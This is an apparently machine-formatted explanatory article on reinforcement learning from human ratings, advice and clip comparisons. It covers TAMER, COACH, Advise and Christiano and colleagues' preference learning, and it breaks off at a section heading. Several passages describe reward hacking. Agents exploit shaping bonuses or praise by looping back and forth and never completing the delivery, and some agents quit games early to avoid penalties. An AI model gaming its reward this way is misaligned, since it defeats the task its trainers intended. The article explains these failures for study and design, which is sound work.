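# Reinforcement learning from human ratings, preferences and advice, and the risk of unprotected exploration

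## How reinforcement learning works and where human judgement enters

Reinforcement learning is a branch of machine learning in which a program, called the agent, learns by trial and error which actions earn the most reward. The reward is a number the agent receives after each action, and in the standard set-up an engineer writes the rule that produces it. Games suit this approach because they already have rules for scoring. For many other tasks, nobody can write down what a good job looks like, although people recognise one when they see it.

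A family of methods therefore replaces the written rule with a person. The person watches the agent and praises or criticises it, advises it, compares two of its attempts or grades a single one, and the agent learns from these judgements. The best-known of these methods is reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF), which developers use to fine-tune chatbots such as ChatGPT. Others train robots, game-playing programs and simulated cars. The person judges the agent's actions but does not control them, so the agent can do damage while it is still learning.

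### A delivery robot in a corridor

A robot carrying a parcel, for example, might start at position 1 in a corridor with six positions, numbered 0 to 5. It can move one position left or right at a time. A mail tray is at position 0, and the person waiting for the parcel sits at a desk at position 5. Leaving the parcel in the tray earns a reward of 2, handing it to the person earns 10, and every other step earns nothing. Either delivery ends the run.

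The robot's position is the state, meaning the information on which it bases its next decision. A move left or right is an action. The policy is the rule that picks an action in each state: "always go right" is one policy, and "flip a coin" is another. A whole run makes a trajectory, and a short stretch of it makes a segment. The return is the sum of the rewards along the way, usually with a discount factor γ between 0 and 1 that shrinks rewards the later they come:

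G = r₀ + γr₁ + γ²r₂ + …

With γ = 0.9, a robot that walks right from position 1 to the desk collects its reward of 10 on the fourth step, for a return of 0.9³ × 10 = 7.29. Turning left to the tray brings 2 at once, so the desk is the better choice. With γ = 0.5, the desk would be worth only 1.25 and the tray would be better. Whoever sets the discount is therefore also deciding what the robot should do.

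The value of a state, V(s), is the return that the robot can expect from that state if it follows a given policy. Under "always go right", position 1 has a value of 7.29 and position 4 has a value of 10. The action value, Q(s, a), is the same quantity for a robot that first takes action a and then follows the policy. Subtracting one from the other gives the advantage:

A(s, a) = Q(s, a) − V(s)

*Recent Advances in Leveraging Human Guidance for Sequential Decision-Making Tasks* (Zhang, Torabi and colleagues, 2021) describes the advantage of an action as its relative gain compared with the average action in that state. Suppose the robot flips a coin at position 1 and goes right everywhere else. Position 1 is then worth the average of 2 and 7.29, about 4.65, and a step to the right has an advantage of about +2.65. If the policy changes so that the robot always goes right, the value of that step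 is still 7.29, but its advantage falls to zero because it is no better than what the robot does anyway. This difference matters when a human says "good", since the person may mean either the action's value or its advantage.

The robot starts without any of these numbers. Suppose its first run ends at the tray, which earns 2. If it always repeats the best action it has found, it will use the tray forever. To find anything better it has to explore, which means sometimes acting against its current estimates. A simple rule is to act at random on a small fraction of steps, say one in twenty. Once the robot's estimates favour going left from every position, this rule makes it step right only once in forty moves (one step in twenty is random, and half of those go left). The desk is four steps away, so the robot walks straight there about once in 2.5 million runs. Better exploration rules shorten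 the wait, but the robot still has to try an action to learn about it, even if the action is bad. If there is an open staircase beside position 3, the robot has to drive down it to learn that doing so is bad.

### Why the reward is often missing or wrong

The corridor is easy because two numbers describe the whole task, but driving is harder because it requires many skills. Li, Peng and Zhou (2022), in *Efficient Learning of Safe Driving Policy via Human-AI Copilot Optimization*, point out that a good driver overtakes, yields, brakes in an emergency and negotiates with other vehicles. They consider it intractable to design a reward by hand that would produce all of these skills.

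Even a correct reward can come too rarely to learn from, as the walk to the desk showed. Engineers often respond by adding smaller rewards along the way. If the robot gets a bonus of 3 for every step towards the desk, delivering the parcel from position 4 earns 10 + 3 = 13. Stepping back to position 3 and forward again, over and over, earns a discounted total of about 14.2. A robot that maximises its return will therefore keep stepping back and forth and never deliver the parcel.

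Researchers call this reward hacking, meaning that the agent earns a high reward through behaviour nobody wanted. *A Survey of Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (Kaufmann, Weng and colleagues, 2023) lists real cases, including agents that gathered intermediate rewards without reaching the goal and agents that quit a game early to avoid penalties.

One way to address the problem is to have the agent imitate a demonstration, but this requires someone who can do the task well. Peng, Mo and colleagues (2025), in *Learning from Active Human Involvement through Proxy Value Propagation*, give the example of a simulated six-legged robot that moves when a controller sets the exact torque at each joint. People cannot supply those torques, though they can see whether the robot is walking. Zhang and colleagues compare a person who judges the agent to a sports coach, whose comments help an athlete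 who is better at the sport than the coach. Kaufmann and colleagues add that imitators struggle to outperform their demonstrator, and that people often do not demonstrate the behaviour they would want from a machine.

So judging is easier than demonstrating, but people may still judge inaccurately. *Human Engagement Providing Evaluative and Informative Advice for Interactive Reinforcement Learning* (Bignold, Cruz and colleagues, 2020) reports a trial in which twenty students worked on a standard test problem, where an underpowered car has to rock back and forth to climb out of a valley. Ten students approved or disapproved of the car's last action, and ten told it which way to accelerate next. The recommendations were almost twice as accurate as the judgements. The students who judged also leaned towards praise, with 66 per cent of their judgements positive.

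The result is a real warning, but it applies more to judging under time pressure than to judging in general. The experimenters explained the best solution to everyone beforehand, which removed the main advantage of judging, that the judge need not know the solution. Each student also had only half a second per step. Bignold and colleagues suspect that many verdicts arrived one step late, when the car had already switched to a different action, whereas late advice such as "go right" was usually still correct.

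### The loop in four steps

Having a person act as the reward function and score every step rarely works. Kaufmann and colleagues explain that it takes too much effort, learning stalls while the agent waits for each score, and people struggle to give consistent numerical scores. Practical methods use less human feedback and have the agent learn more from it. These methods share a loop of four steps.

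1. The agent acts. Its current policy produces behaviour, either in a simulator or in the world.
2. A human judges. The person sees some of that behaviour, live or as a recording, and responds to it.
3. A learner interprets the judgement. It turns a word, a click or a grade into numbers from which a policy can learn.
4. The policy changes, and the agent goes back to acting, now in a somewhat different way.

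The forms of feedback differ mainly at the second step.

| Form | What the human responds to | What the human gives | In the corridor |
|---|---|---|---|
| Praise or criticism | An action the agent has just taken | "Good" or "bad", or a small number | "Good" after a step right |
| Advice | The state the agent is in | An action to take or avoid | "Go right" at position 1 |
| Comparison | Two segments or trajectories | Which of them is better | The desk run beats the tray run |
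| Rating | One segment or trajectory | A grade on a scale | Two stars for the tray run |

Advice fits the order of the loop only loosely, because the person speaks before the agent acts. This timing is an advantage because, as Bignold and colleagues note, praise can reinforce a behaviour only after the agent has shown it, while advice can lead the agent to an action it has never tried. Advice also carries more information. Picking one action out of eight conveys three bits, while a yes or no conveys one. A comparison also conveys only one bit, so the learner can find out from it that the desk run was better, but not that it was worth five times as much.

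Most of the difficulty lies in the third step. *Mapping out the Space of Human Feedback for Reinforcement Learning* (Metz, Lindner and colleagues, 2024) treats this step as translating what the interface measured into a form that can update a reward model, a learned function that predicts how much reward an action in a given state should get. *Reinforcement learning with human advice* (Najar and Chetouani, 2020) distinguishes four places where feedback can enter: the reward function, the value function, the policy, and the choice of the next action. "Good" after a robot steps right could mean an extra reward for that step, a high action value, or a positive advantage, which means the step was better than the robot's average behaviour. If it means a positive advantage, a trainer may fall silent once the robot always goes right because the step is no longer better than average, not because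 she has changed her mind.

Kaufmann and colleagues stress that a reward model also lets the agent keep practising while it waits for new labels, so nobody has to be present all the time. This keeps the demand on people's time manageable, but it also means that the agent may be acting with nobody watching.

The ideas behind the loop are old. Alan Turing's 1948 report *Intelligent Machinery* discussed educating simple machines by rewards and punishments, and one of his designs received these through two separate inputs. In 1959 John McCarthy described an "Advice Taker" that could learn by being told, and by 1981 a card-playing program accepted advice as written rules. From about 2001 researchers let people reward a learning agent directly, and later work added critiques of single actions. In 2011 two groups independently introduced preference-based reinforcement learning, which replaces numerical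 rewards with judgements of which behaviour is better. In 2017 Paul Christiano and colleagues used such comparisons, made between short video clips, to train deep neural networks. Within five years language-model developers had adopted the approach and named it RLHF.

### Passive and active involvement

None of this specifies what the human can do when the agent is about to make a serious mistake. Li and colleagues raised this point in 2022, in the introduction to their paper on Human-AI Copilot Optimization, a method for training a simulated car with a human supervisor at the wheel. They wrote that earlier work had people either advise the agent on which action is good or evaluate trajectories it had already collected. They called both kinds of human involvement passive and objected that the agent meanwhile "explores the environment without protection".

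Li and colleagues instead have a person watch live and step in. Some earlier systems let the person end the run, but nobody can instantly reset a real car in traffic, so here the person takes over the controls. Peng and colleagues, a team that overlaps with theirs, later named this approach "active human involvement". Later work on takeover has kept the term, and *Predictive Preference Learning from Human Interventions* (2025) uses it for a group of methods that includes Human-AI Copilot Optimization. Robot researchers have since begun to automate part of the supervisor's job. In *UniIntervene++* (2026), a learned agent decides when to intervene, with the human as a backup.

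The line between passive and active methods is not drawn consistently. Li and colleagues cite one method that learns from live praise as passive in their introduction, then list it under shared human-AI control a page later. Peng and colleagues class preferences as passive in one passage and as a separate category in another, and they discuss a method that learns from live praise under the active heading. The confusion seems to come from the speed of response. A trainer who watches live can react within a second, but a negative rating does not stop a robot that is already on the stairs.

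A cleaner test is whether the human can prevent an action from taking effect. *Cycle-of-Learning for Autonomous Systems from Human Interaction* (Waytowich, Goecks and Lawhern, 2018) had already sorted methods by who has control. The human has full control during a demonstration, shares it with the machine when able to intervene, and has none when only evaluating. By this test, live praise, comparisons and ratings are all passive. Advice is also passive as long as the agent can ignore it. In the trial by Bignold and colleagues, the car carried out every recommendation it received, so the adviser in effect controlled the car for that one step.

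Most surveys instead sort the field by type of feedback, but they use conflicting terms. Najar and Chetouani use "advice" for any teaching signal, including praise, that a person can give without performing the task. They divide advice about particular situations into guidance on future actions and feedback on past ones, and they count preferences as evaluative feedback. Zhang and colleagues treat evaluative feedback and preferences as separate types, alongside high-level goals, demonstrations that do not record the actions, and human attention. Kaufmann and colleagues describe each type by six attributes, such as how many behaviours the person judges at once and whether the judgement concerns a single step or a whole run. Metz and colleagues identify nine dimensions after surveying 141 papers. Retzlaff, Das and colleagues (2024), in *Human-in-the-Loop Reinforcement Learning*, sort by project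 phase rather than feedback type, and put evaluative feedback, action advice, preferences and demonstrations together in the learning phase.

These schemes are more useful than the passive/active split for someone designing a learner, because a comparison and a grade need different mathematics even though both are passive. They are less useful for someone worried about accidents. Kaufmann and colleagues come closest to addressing that concern with an attribute called involvement, which separates behaviour that the human only observes from behaviour that the human produces or helps to produce. Even this attribute puts a bad grade for a fall down a real staircase in the same class as a bad grade for a simulated fall.

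## Learning from live praise, criticism and advice

The simplest way to judge an agent is to watch it and press one key for "good" and another for "bad". Some early projects used these presses directly as rewards of +1 and −1 and got useful results, for example with a prosthetic arm and with a program that took part in an online chat room. But people praise in ways that do not fit the definition of a reward, and an algorithm that ignores this can learn to avoid what its trainer is trying to teach.

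### How people praise

A reward covers one step. In the corridor, the first three steps towards the desk earn nothing, and the algorithm has to work out that they led to the reward of 10 at the end. A person watching can see the desk, so she says "good" after the first step because of where it leads. Her praise already reflects the long-term effects that the algorithm would otherwise have to calculate. Knox and Stone (2009) built one of the best-known methods in this family on that observation, in *Interactively Shaping Agents via Human Reinforcement*.

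Trainers also lean towards praise, as the students in Bignold and colleagues' study did. Knox and Stone (2014), in *Framing Reinforcement Learning from Human Reward*, collected figures from earlier experiments. In a simulated cooking task, 16 of 18 trainers gave more praise than criticism during the first quarter of the session, when the agent was generally at its worst. In two other experiments, one with the game Tetris and one with the underpowered car in the valley, 45 of 46 trainers gave more praise than criticism, and the other gave equal amounts. Eight of the Tetris trainers praised more than they criticised even though their agents could not clear ten lines in a game.

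Praise also comes late. MacGlashan, Ho and colleagues (2017), in *Interactive Learning from Policy-Dependent Human Feedback*, put the usual delay at 0.2 to 0.8 seconds. In that time, a robot that picks a new action thirty times a second takes 6 to 24 more actions.

Several experiments found that people press the feedback keys less often as training goes on. They may be tired, or they may see no point in praising something the agent now does every time.

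### Praise that keeps the agent from finishing

Trainers' bias towards praise does the most damage when the agent is far-sighted. Suppose a trainer gives the delivery robot +1 for every step right but scolds steps left less reliably, so they average −0.2. With a discount factor of 0.99, walking from position 1 to the desk earns four praises, worth about 3.9, and then the run ends. Alternating right and left steps forever is worth about 40. Even if the trainer presses the praise button ten times for the delivery instead of once, the direct walk is worth only about 12.7. A robot that maximises its return will therefore keep stepping back and forth and never deliver the parcel.

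Knox and Stone call this the positive circuits problem, and others call it positive reward cycles. Knox and Stone give the example of a loop that averages 0.5 per step, which has a value of about 50 at a discount factor of 0.99. Without discounting, the loop's value is infinite, so no amount of praise at the goal can outweigh it. The bonus for steps towards the desk in the earlier corridor example had the same effect, but that was an engineer's mistake, whereas the trainer here has done what nearly all trainers do.

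To see how common the problem is, Knox and Stone used records of 19 people training the car in the valley to build a model of each person's feedback. A learner then practised against each model for 4,000 runs, at discount factors from 0 to 1. With a factor of 1, all 19 models led to the worst possible score, meaning that the car never got out of the valley within the 400-step limit. With a factor of 0.99, 18 models led to that score. The cars that failed collected more predicted praise than the cars that succeeded.

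Those trainers had originally taught an agent that looked only at immediate praise, so they might have behaved differently with a far-sighted one. Knox and Stone therefore ran a live version, in which people recruited online taught a simulated robot to cross a 30-cell grid where the shortest route took 19 moves. Each of the 42 people whose data they kept worked with one of five discount factors. The robots reached the goal less often as the factor rose. The groups were small, at seven to ten people each, but the difference between the lowest and highest factors was too large to attribute to chance (p = 0.0006). After training, 35 of the 42 feedback models contained at least one loop with net praise, as did half of the models from people who had mostly criticised.

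One remedy is to stop the task from ending. In a follow-up with 107 trainers, a robot that reached the goal went straight back to the start, so finishing no longer cut off the praise. Far-sighted robots now did about as well as short-sighted ones. When Knox and Stone blocked the usual route, nine of 19 successfully trained robots with a discount factor of 0.99 found another, but none with a factor below 0.9 did. The far-sighted robots had learned where the goal was, while the others had mostly learned a sequence of moves.

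This remedy has so far depended on a very small world. The program recalculated the value of all 30 cells about 40 times per move. When it concentrated on the cells near the robot instead, as it would have to in any large environment, the median time to first reach the goal rose from 70 steps to 250. Praise made familiar cells look better than unexplored ones, so the robot kept returning to the familiar ones.

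### TAMER: predicting what the trainer will say

The other remedy is to make the agent completely short-sighted. If praise already accounts for an action's long-term effects, the agent can ignore the future and do whatever earns the most praise now. In the example above, a step right earns 1 and a step left earns −0.2, so a short-sighted robot walks straight to the desk.

Knox and Stone turned this idea into a method in 2009 and named it TAMER, for Training an Agent Manually via Evaluative Reinforcement. They assume that the trainer has some rule H(s, a) in her head that fixes how much she approves of action a in state s. The agent keeps an estimate of this rule, written Ĥ. At each step it calculates Ĥ for every available action and takes the one with the highest value:

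a = argmax Ĥ(s, a)

When the trainer, who is watching, presses a key, TAMER must determine which action the press was about. In the car experiment, a new action began every 150 milliseconds, and Knox and Stone assumed that a press comes between 0.2 and 0.6 seconds after its target, with every delay in that range equally likely. If the press comes at the end of a step, the step just finished gets no credit because nobody reacts that fast. The step before it gets 25 per cent of the credit because it covers a quarter of the possible delays, and the two steps before that get 37.5 per cent each.

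The algorithm next compares the press h with what it would have predicted for this weighted mix of steps:

error = h − Σ cₜ Ĥ(sₜ, aₜ)

Here cₜ is the share of credit for step t. The program adjusts Ĥ to shrink the error, and the agent acts again. If the trainer doesn't press anything, this version leaves Ĥ unchanged, since she may have looked away or decided that the agent is good enough.

TAMER needed no random exploration in the tasks Knox and Stone tried. When the trainer criticises an action, its predicted value drops until another action has a higher value, and the agent tries that one instead. This works as long as the trainer knows which actions are bad, but she usually has to see a bad action before she can discourage it. Knox and Stone motivated their method with the example of a self-driving car, which should not learn by crashing into road barriers. TAMER can reduce the number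 of crashes needed for learning, but it does not prevent the car from crashing a first time.

Nine people trained Tetris agents using two keys, without being told how the agents learned. Each person had two practice runs before the one that counted. By their third game, the agents cleared an average of 65.89 lines. Another method that also learned by small updates cleared 5 lines at that stage and peaked at 50 after 120 games. Other programs of the time eventually cleared hundreds of thousands of lines, but they learned nothing in their first hundred games or more. Human feedback therefore sped up early learning, but the agents' best scores stayed far below those of these programs. Most of the trainers stopped giving feedback by the end of the fifth game, saying they did not think they could make the agent any better.

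The early version needed a short list of hand-picked measurements, such as the heights of the Tetris columns. In *Deep TAMER*, Warnell, Waytowich and colleagues (2017) replaced these with a neural network that works from the pixels on the screen. Two successive images contain 51,200 numbers, far too many to learn about from a few hundred key presses. So they first trained part of the network, without human input, to compress images from random play into 100 numbers. They also stored every press and reused it many times, because trainers pressed a key only about once in 25 steps.

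They tested the method on the Atari game Bowling, where standard deep reinforcement learning scored between 35 and 70 out of 270 even after days of training. Nine people each played two games, practised giving feedback for ten minutes and then trained a fresh agent for fifteen. After seven minutes the average agent was better than the average trainer. After fifteen minutes it was better than a professional game tester, and six of the nine agents beat the person who had trained them. Nine other people used the original TAMER with the same pixel input, and their agents learned nothing useful.

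This is good evidence that people can teach a skill they do not have themselves, though the experiment covers one game that suits the method unusually well. A bowler makes a few decisions per ball, and the trainer can see from the falling pins whether they were right. The trainers waited for the pins to fall, so they gave feedback two to four seconds after the throw. A wide window of up to four seconds worked better than the narrower one that Knox and Stone had suggested. The window would be harder to choose in a game where results do not appear at such a clear moment.

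### COACH: praise as a comparison with current behaviour

TAMER assumes that the trainer's opinion of each action is fixed, or at least changes slowly. MacGlashan and colleagues tested this assumption by asking people online to train a virtual dog. The dog had to walk to a yellow square without stepping on green ones, and after every step the participants moved a slider between −50 (a mild electric shock) and +50 (praise and treats). The experimenters had programmed all of the dog's behaviour in advance. For the first two walks, some participants saw a bad dog that went straight through the green squares, some a mediocre dog that took a detour, and some a good dog that took the shortest route that avoided them. On the third walk, every dog took the detour.

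The first step of that third walk was the same for everyone, but the verdicts differed.

| Earlier behaviour | Mean score for the same step | Median |
|---|---|---|
| Bad | +9.8 | +24 |
| Mediocre | −18.3 | −23.5 |
| Good | −10.8 | −18 |

People praised the detour when it was an improvement and punished it otherwise. MacGlashan and colleagues conclude that praise works like the advantage, which would also explain why people give less of it as the agent learns.

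The middle row fits less well. A dog that repeats its usual detour has neither improved nor got worse, so its advantage should be zero, yet it received the harshest average score. The participants seem to have punished the lack of progress. The result comes from a single step in a very simple task, but it shows that the same action can earn praise or punishment depending on what came before.

If praise measures advantage, it can go directly into a standard learning rule. Policy-gradient methods describe the policy π by a set of adjustable numbers θ and change these in the direction that raises the expected return J:

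∇J(θ) = E[ ∇ log π(a|s) · A(s, a) ]

The term ∇ log π(a|s) is the direction that makes action a more likely in state s. An action with a positive advantage becomes more likely and one with a negative advantage becomes less likely. Normally the program has to estimate the advantage from rewards. MacGlashan and colleagues put the human's feedback f in its place and called the result COACH, for Convergent Actor-Critic by Humans:

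θ ← θ + α · f · ∇ log π(a|s)

Here α is the size of each learning step. Suppose the delivery robot goes right from position 1 half of the time, and a single number sets this probability through an S-shaped (logistic) curve. With α = 1, one "good" after a step right raises the probability from 0.5 to 0.62, and a second raises it to 0.71. If the trainer then stops praising the robot and says nothing, f is zero and the probability stays at 0.71.

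To account for delay, COACH applies each press to the action taken a fixed number of steps earlier. It also keeps a fading record of earlier actions, called an eligibility trace, so that one press can strengthen a whole sequence. The trainer can choose how quickly the record fades.

MacGlashan and colleagues tried the method on a TurtleBot, a small wheeled robot with a camera, which chose among five actions every 33 milliseconds. The trainer used a game controller with buttons for +1, +4 and −1. The +1 and −1 buttons affected roughly the last second of behaviour, while the record of past behaviour used by the +4 button took almost four minutes to fade by half. The robot learned five behaviours, such as following a ball or backing away from it, in under two minutes each. To teach one of them, going to a cylinder, the trainer used a technique from animal training. The trainer first taught the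 robot to follow a ball, then used the ball to lead it to the cylinder and pressed +4. After that, the robot went to the cylinder without the ball.

The robot learned three of the five behaviours with TAMER but not the two that combined several skills, and it tended to forget earlier lessons. In a small demonstration of why this happened, the trainer used many quick presses to teach the robot to stay still when it saw the ball, and then to drive forward when it saw the cylinder. When both objects were in view, the robot correctly stayed still, and the trainer rewarded it with one press. The robot then drove off because the single press led TAMER to lower its estimate of the value of staying still, whereas under COACH any praise makes the praised action more likely. The comparison helps explain the mechanism but is weak evidence about ordinary users, because the only trainer was a co-author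 who knew how COACH worked.

*Deep Reinforcement Learning from Policy-Dependent Human Feedback* (Arumugam, Lee and colleagues, 2019) extended COACH to neural networks. Its agents learned tasks in the video game Minecraft from raw pixels, with 10 to 15 minutes of live feedback. The theory requires the agent to pick its actions at random according to their probabilities, but people found such an agent hard to judge, so Deep COACH always takes the most likely action.

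### Which reading is right

The two methods interpret "good" differently, and a third possibility is that a trainer is actually giving a reward for each step. Shah, Halpern and colleagues (2021) compared all three interpretations in *Convergence of a Human-in-the-Loop Policy-Gradient Algorithm With Eligibility Trace*. They used E-COACH, a variant that gives less weight to feedback later in a run, because they had found that the original COACH ignores the discount factor. If going left earns 4 and then 10, and going right earns 10 at once, right is the better choice for any discount factor below 0.6. When its feedback consists of such rewards, COACH would go left whatever the factor.

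Their test used a 10 by 10 grid. A program rather than a person supplied the feedback, and each agent had 150 runs, with results averaged over ten agents. They also included Q-learning, a standard algorithm that estimates action values from one-step rewards. The table uses the corridor to show what each type of feedback would look like at position 1, for a robot that flips a coin there.

| Type of feedback | Right / left at position 1 | TAMER | E-COACH | Q-learning |
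|---|---|---|---|---|
| Reward for the step | 0 / 2 | Did badly | Did well | Did well |
| Whether the action matches the trainer's policy | 1 / 0 | Did well | Did well | Did well |
| Advantage | +2.65 / −2.65 | Had difficulty | Did well | Did well |

In the first row, the trainer gives literal rewards, and a TAMER robot takes the 2 at the mail tray and never goes to the desk because it maximizes only immediate reward. The advantage row is more surprising, because a greedy agent should pick the action with the highest advantage, which is also the one with the highest value. But advantages change whenever the policy does, so Ĥ always lags behind them. Shah and colleagues mention that TAMER did well with this kind of feedback in other experiments.

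Shah and colleagues prove that E-COACH converges under all three types of feedback, but their proof for the second type assumes that a trainer who approves of every action keeps approving forever. If the task ends at the desk, the approval ends too. At a discount factor of 0.99, the direct walk then earns about 3.9, while alternating between right (1) and left (0) earns about 50, so the positive cycle returns. E-COACH is far-sighted, so it needs the same protection as any other far-sighted learner.

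Real trainers probably do not fit any row exactly. Shah and colleagues cite behavioural evidence that people rarely give one-step rewards. Trainers' feedback cannot be pure advantage either, because the advantages of a policy's own actions average out to zero, whereas 45 of 46 trainers gave more praise than criticism. In COACH, extra praise cancels out on average if the trainer adds the same amount to every action in a given state, since it pushes all of the actions up equally. Deep COACH always takes the most likely action, so the extra praise does not cancel out and instead strengthens whatever the agent is already doing.

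On balance, the evidence favours COACH's interpretation of feedback for trainers who adjust their standards as the agent improves, and TAMER's for trainers who keep to a fixed standard. Nobody knows in advance which kind of trainer a new user will be. *A Unified Framework for Dynamic Reward Shaping in Reinforcement Learning* (2026), a survey of ways to supplement rewards, draws on COACH to argue that the distinction between a reward and an advantage matters for other signals that depend on how good the learner already is, even when no human is involved. It leaves open whether confusing the two makes methods that use those signals unstable.

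### Treating verdicts as evidence

There is a more cautious way to use the same key presses. In 2013 Shane Griffith and colleagues introduced Advise, which takes each "right" or "wrong" as a piece of evidence about whether an action is the best one. Suppose the trainer's verdict is correct with probability C, her errors are independent, and the action was equally likely to be right or wrong beforehand. Let Δ be the number of approvals minus the number of disapprovals. Bayes' rule then gives:

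P(action is right) = C^Δ / (C^Δ + (1 − C)^Δ)

For a trainer who is correct 80 per cent of the time and has given two more approvals than disapprovals, the formula gives 0.64 / (0.64 + 0.04), or about 0.94. A third net approval would raise it to 0.98. With C = 0.5 the result is always 0.5, as it should be for a trainer who presses keys at random.

Advise then multiplies these probabilities by those the agent has learned from its own experience. Suppose the robot has two actions and its own estimate gives "right" a probability of 0.3. Combining this with the trainer's 0.94 raises it to about 0.87. The trainer can therefore overrule a weak estimate, but strong evidence from real rewards can still outweigh a few presses.

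Silence does no harm here because it leaves Δ unchanged, and extra praise is less of a problem than it would be as a reward because the robot cannot collect it by walking in circles. The weak point is the assumption that errors are independent. If a trainer's verdicts regularly arrive one step late, as they may have done in the trial by Bignold and colleagues, the same wrong verdict can be recorded repeatedly, and each repeat raises the calculated probability that it is right. The dog study raises another difficulty, because a trainer who praises a detour today and punishes it tomorrow may be teaching sensibly, but Advise would treat her as inconsistent.

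Despite its name, Advise still works from judgements of past actions. In *Where to Add Actions in Human-in-the-Loop Reinforcement Learning*, Mandel, Liu and colleagues (2017) instead let a person add to the actions an agent can take. Their method is meant for tasks with too many possible actions to try them all, such as choosing a piece of text to show someone. The agent starts with a short list of actions and asks an expert to add a new one in a particular state. Since the expert's time is scarce, the algorithm picks the state where a new action seems likely to improve results the most. It performed well even with poor experts, although these experts were simulated. The agent still decides whether to use the suggested action, and learns from what happens.

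### The trainer has to be there

All of these methods except the last need somebody to watch the agent almost continuously. People can easily do this for fifteen minutes, but the tasks they have taught in that time are small. Harder tasks need more feedback, but people get bored or decide that the agent is good enough.

Showing trainers more information can keep them engaged, but it does not always produce better agents. In a 2013 experiment with 51 people, described in *Using Informative Behavior to Increase Engagement in the TAMER Framework*, Li, Hung and colleagues added a graph to the Tetris training display. Some trainers saw how the agent's score was changing, and others saw how uncertain the agent was about each move. Both groups trained for longer and gave more feedback than people with no graph, and the uncertainty group gave the most. The score graph led to better agents, but agents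 trained with the uncertainty graph played worse than those trained with no graph, apparently because the trainers were trying to lower the displayed uncertainty instead of teaching the game.

A newer approach is to record the feedback and continue learning from it after the person has left. TAMER already allows a simple form of this, since the agent can keep acting on its last Ĥ. GUIDE, a 2024 system, goes further by training a model to imitate the person's scores and using that model to guide further learning. In *Pref-GUIDE*, Ji and Chen (2025) examined the data from that project, in which 50 people each scored agents live for five or ten minutes in three simulated games. The same person often gave very different scores to very similar behaviour. Ji and Chen suspect that people reward any sign of effort at first and later expect results, which would agree with the dog study.

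They therefore use each score only in comparison with its neighbours. Their program takes ten successive scores, covering five seconds, and turns them into 45 pairs, each recording which of two moments the person liked better. If two scores differ by less than 5 per cent of the full range, the pair counts as a tie. A reward model then learns from these pairs, much as it would from direct comparisons between clips. In a second version, all the evaluators' models vote on each pair, so that one careless person does less harm.

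Both versions address what happens after the live session. The voting version did best, and in the more complex games it beat agents trained on detailed rewards that experts had written. The single-person version beat GUIDE's imitation of scores only when the person's feedback was good.

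## Learning a reward from comparisons of short clips

Ji and Chen turned live scores into pairwise comparisons after the session had ended. Asking for comparisons directly is simpler. People don't have to keep their scoring consistent, and they can watch recorded clips when they have time instead of watching the agent live.

An agent that learns an Atari game from scratch may take 50 million steps, or more than 900 hours of play at 15 steps a second. No trainer could give live feedback on all of that. In *Deep Reinforcement Learning from Human Preferences*, Christiano, Leike and colleagues (2017) trained such agents with about five hours of human work each. People saw less than 1 per cent of what an agent did, and a reward model scored the rest.

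### Three processes side by side

The method uses one neural network as the policy and another as the reward model, written r̂, which scores one moment of behaviour at a time. Three processes run simultaneously.

1. The policy acts in a simulator, and an ordinary reinforcement learning algorithm adjusts it to earn as much predicted reward as possible.
2. A program cuts short segments out of the recorded trajectories and sends them in pairs to a person, who watches them as clips.
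3. A second learning program fits the reward model to the person's answers, and the first process uses the updated model from then on.

These processes run in parallel, so the reward changes while the agent is trying to maximise it. Christiano and colleagues chose policy-gradient algorithms, the family that includes COACH, because they cope fairly well with a changing reward. On the robot tasks they also raised the bonus for varied actions, so that the agent would not settle too early on the behaviour the first reward model favoured.

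Each clip lasts between one and two seconds. The instructions told labellers to pick the clip "in which better things happen" and to judge each clip only by what they could see in it. Labellers could answer that the left clip was better, the right clip was better, the two were equally good, or "can't tell". The program discards pairs marked "can't tell" and stores the rest. Labellers took three to five seconds per answer on average.

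### From a choice to a probability

To learn from a choice, the program needs a formula that connects it with the numbers in the reward model. Christiano and colleagues add up the predicted rewards over each clip, which gives two sums, R₁ and R₂. They then assume that a person prefers clip 1 with probability

P(1 ≻ 2) = exp(R₁) / (exp(R₁) + exp(R₂)) = 1 / (1 + exp(−(R₁ − R₂)))

This is the Bradley-Terry model, published in 1952 for ranking things from paired comparisons. Chess uses the same kind of model, in which the gap between two players' Elo ratings predicts how often one will beat the other. A gap of 1 in summed reward corresponds to about 174 Elo points. When two clips have equal sums, the formula gives each a 50% chance of being preferred, and the chance for the clip with the higher sum approaches 100% as the gap grows.

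The formula assumes that people add up the good and bad moments in a clip, regardless of their order. A later section covers other accounts of how people compare clips.

The reward model starts with random settings, so its first predictions are worthless. Training consists of lowering a penalty called the cross-entropy loss, which is large when the model gave a low probability to the answer the person chose:

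loss = −[μ₁ ln P(1 ≻ 2) + μ₂ ln P(2 ≻ 1)]

The two numbers μ₁ and μ₂ record the answer. They are 1 and 0 if the person chose the first clip, 0 and 1 if the person chose the second, and 0.5 each for a tie.

One correction comes on top. People press the wrong key now and then, even when the better clip is obvious, but the formula treats such a slip as almost impossible. Christiano and colleagues therefore assume that 10 per cent of answers are random, which changes the predicted probability to

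P′ = 0.9P + 0.05

### One update in numbers

Suppose the first clip shows the delivery robot rolling towards the desk and the second shows it turning back. The current reward model's predicted rewards sum to 2 over the first clip and 1 over the second. The Bradley-Terry formula gives a probability of 0.73 that a person will choose the first clip, or 0.71 with the correction for random answers.

If the person chooses the first clip, the loss is −ln 0.71, or about 0.34. The program uses the slope of the loss to find changes that reduce it, which here means raising the first sum and lowering the second. In practice the program adjusts the weights of a network, but the direction is easier to see if we treat the two sums as the adjustable numbers and use a learning step of size 1.

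| Answer | Loss before the update | Sums after the update |
|---|---|---|
| First clip is better | 0.35 | 2.25 and 0.75 |
| Second clip is better | 1.23 | 1.39 and 1.61 |
| Equally good | 0.79 | 1.82 and 1.18 |
| Can't tell | None | 2 and 1 |

The expected answer widens the gap between the two sums from 1 to 1.5. The unexpected answer moves each sum more than twice as far and reverses their order. A tie moves the sums closer together.

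The correction for random answers matters most when the model is already confident. If the predicted rewards sum to 10 for the first clip and 0 for the second, a vote for the second clip would produce a loss of 10 without the correction and would change the model strongly. With the correction, the loss is about 3 and the vote barely changes the model, so the program in effect treats the vote as a mistake.

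A single comparison doesn't show which moment decided the answer, and the update pushes the predicted reward of all 25 steps in an Atari clip in the same direction. Over many pairs, uneventful frames appear in preferred and rejected clips alike, so their pushes roughly cancel, while the frame in which the ball gets past the opponent appears mostly in preferred clips. The reward model therefore learns which moments matter and gives the agent a reward at every step, although people compare only whole clips.

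### Keeping the reward model usable

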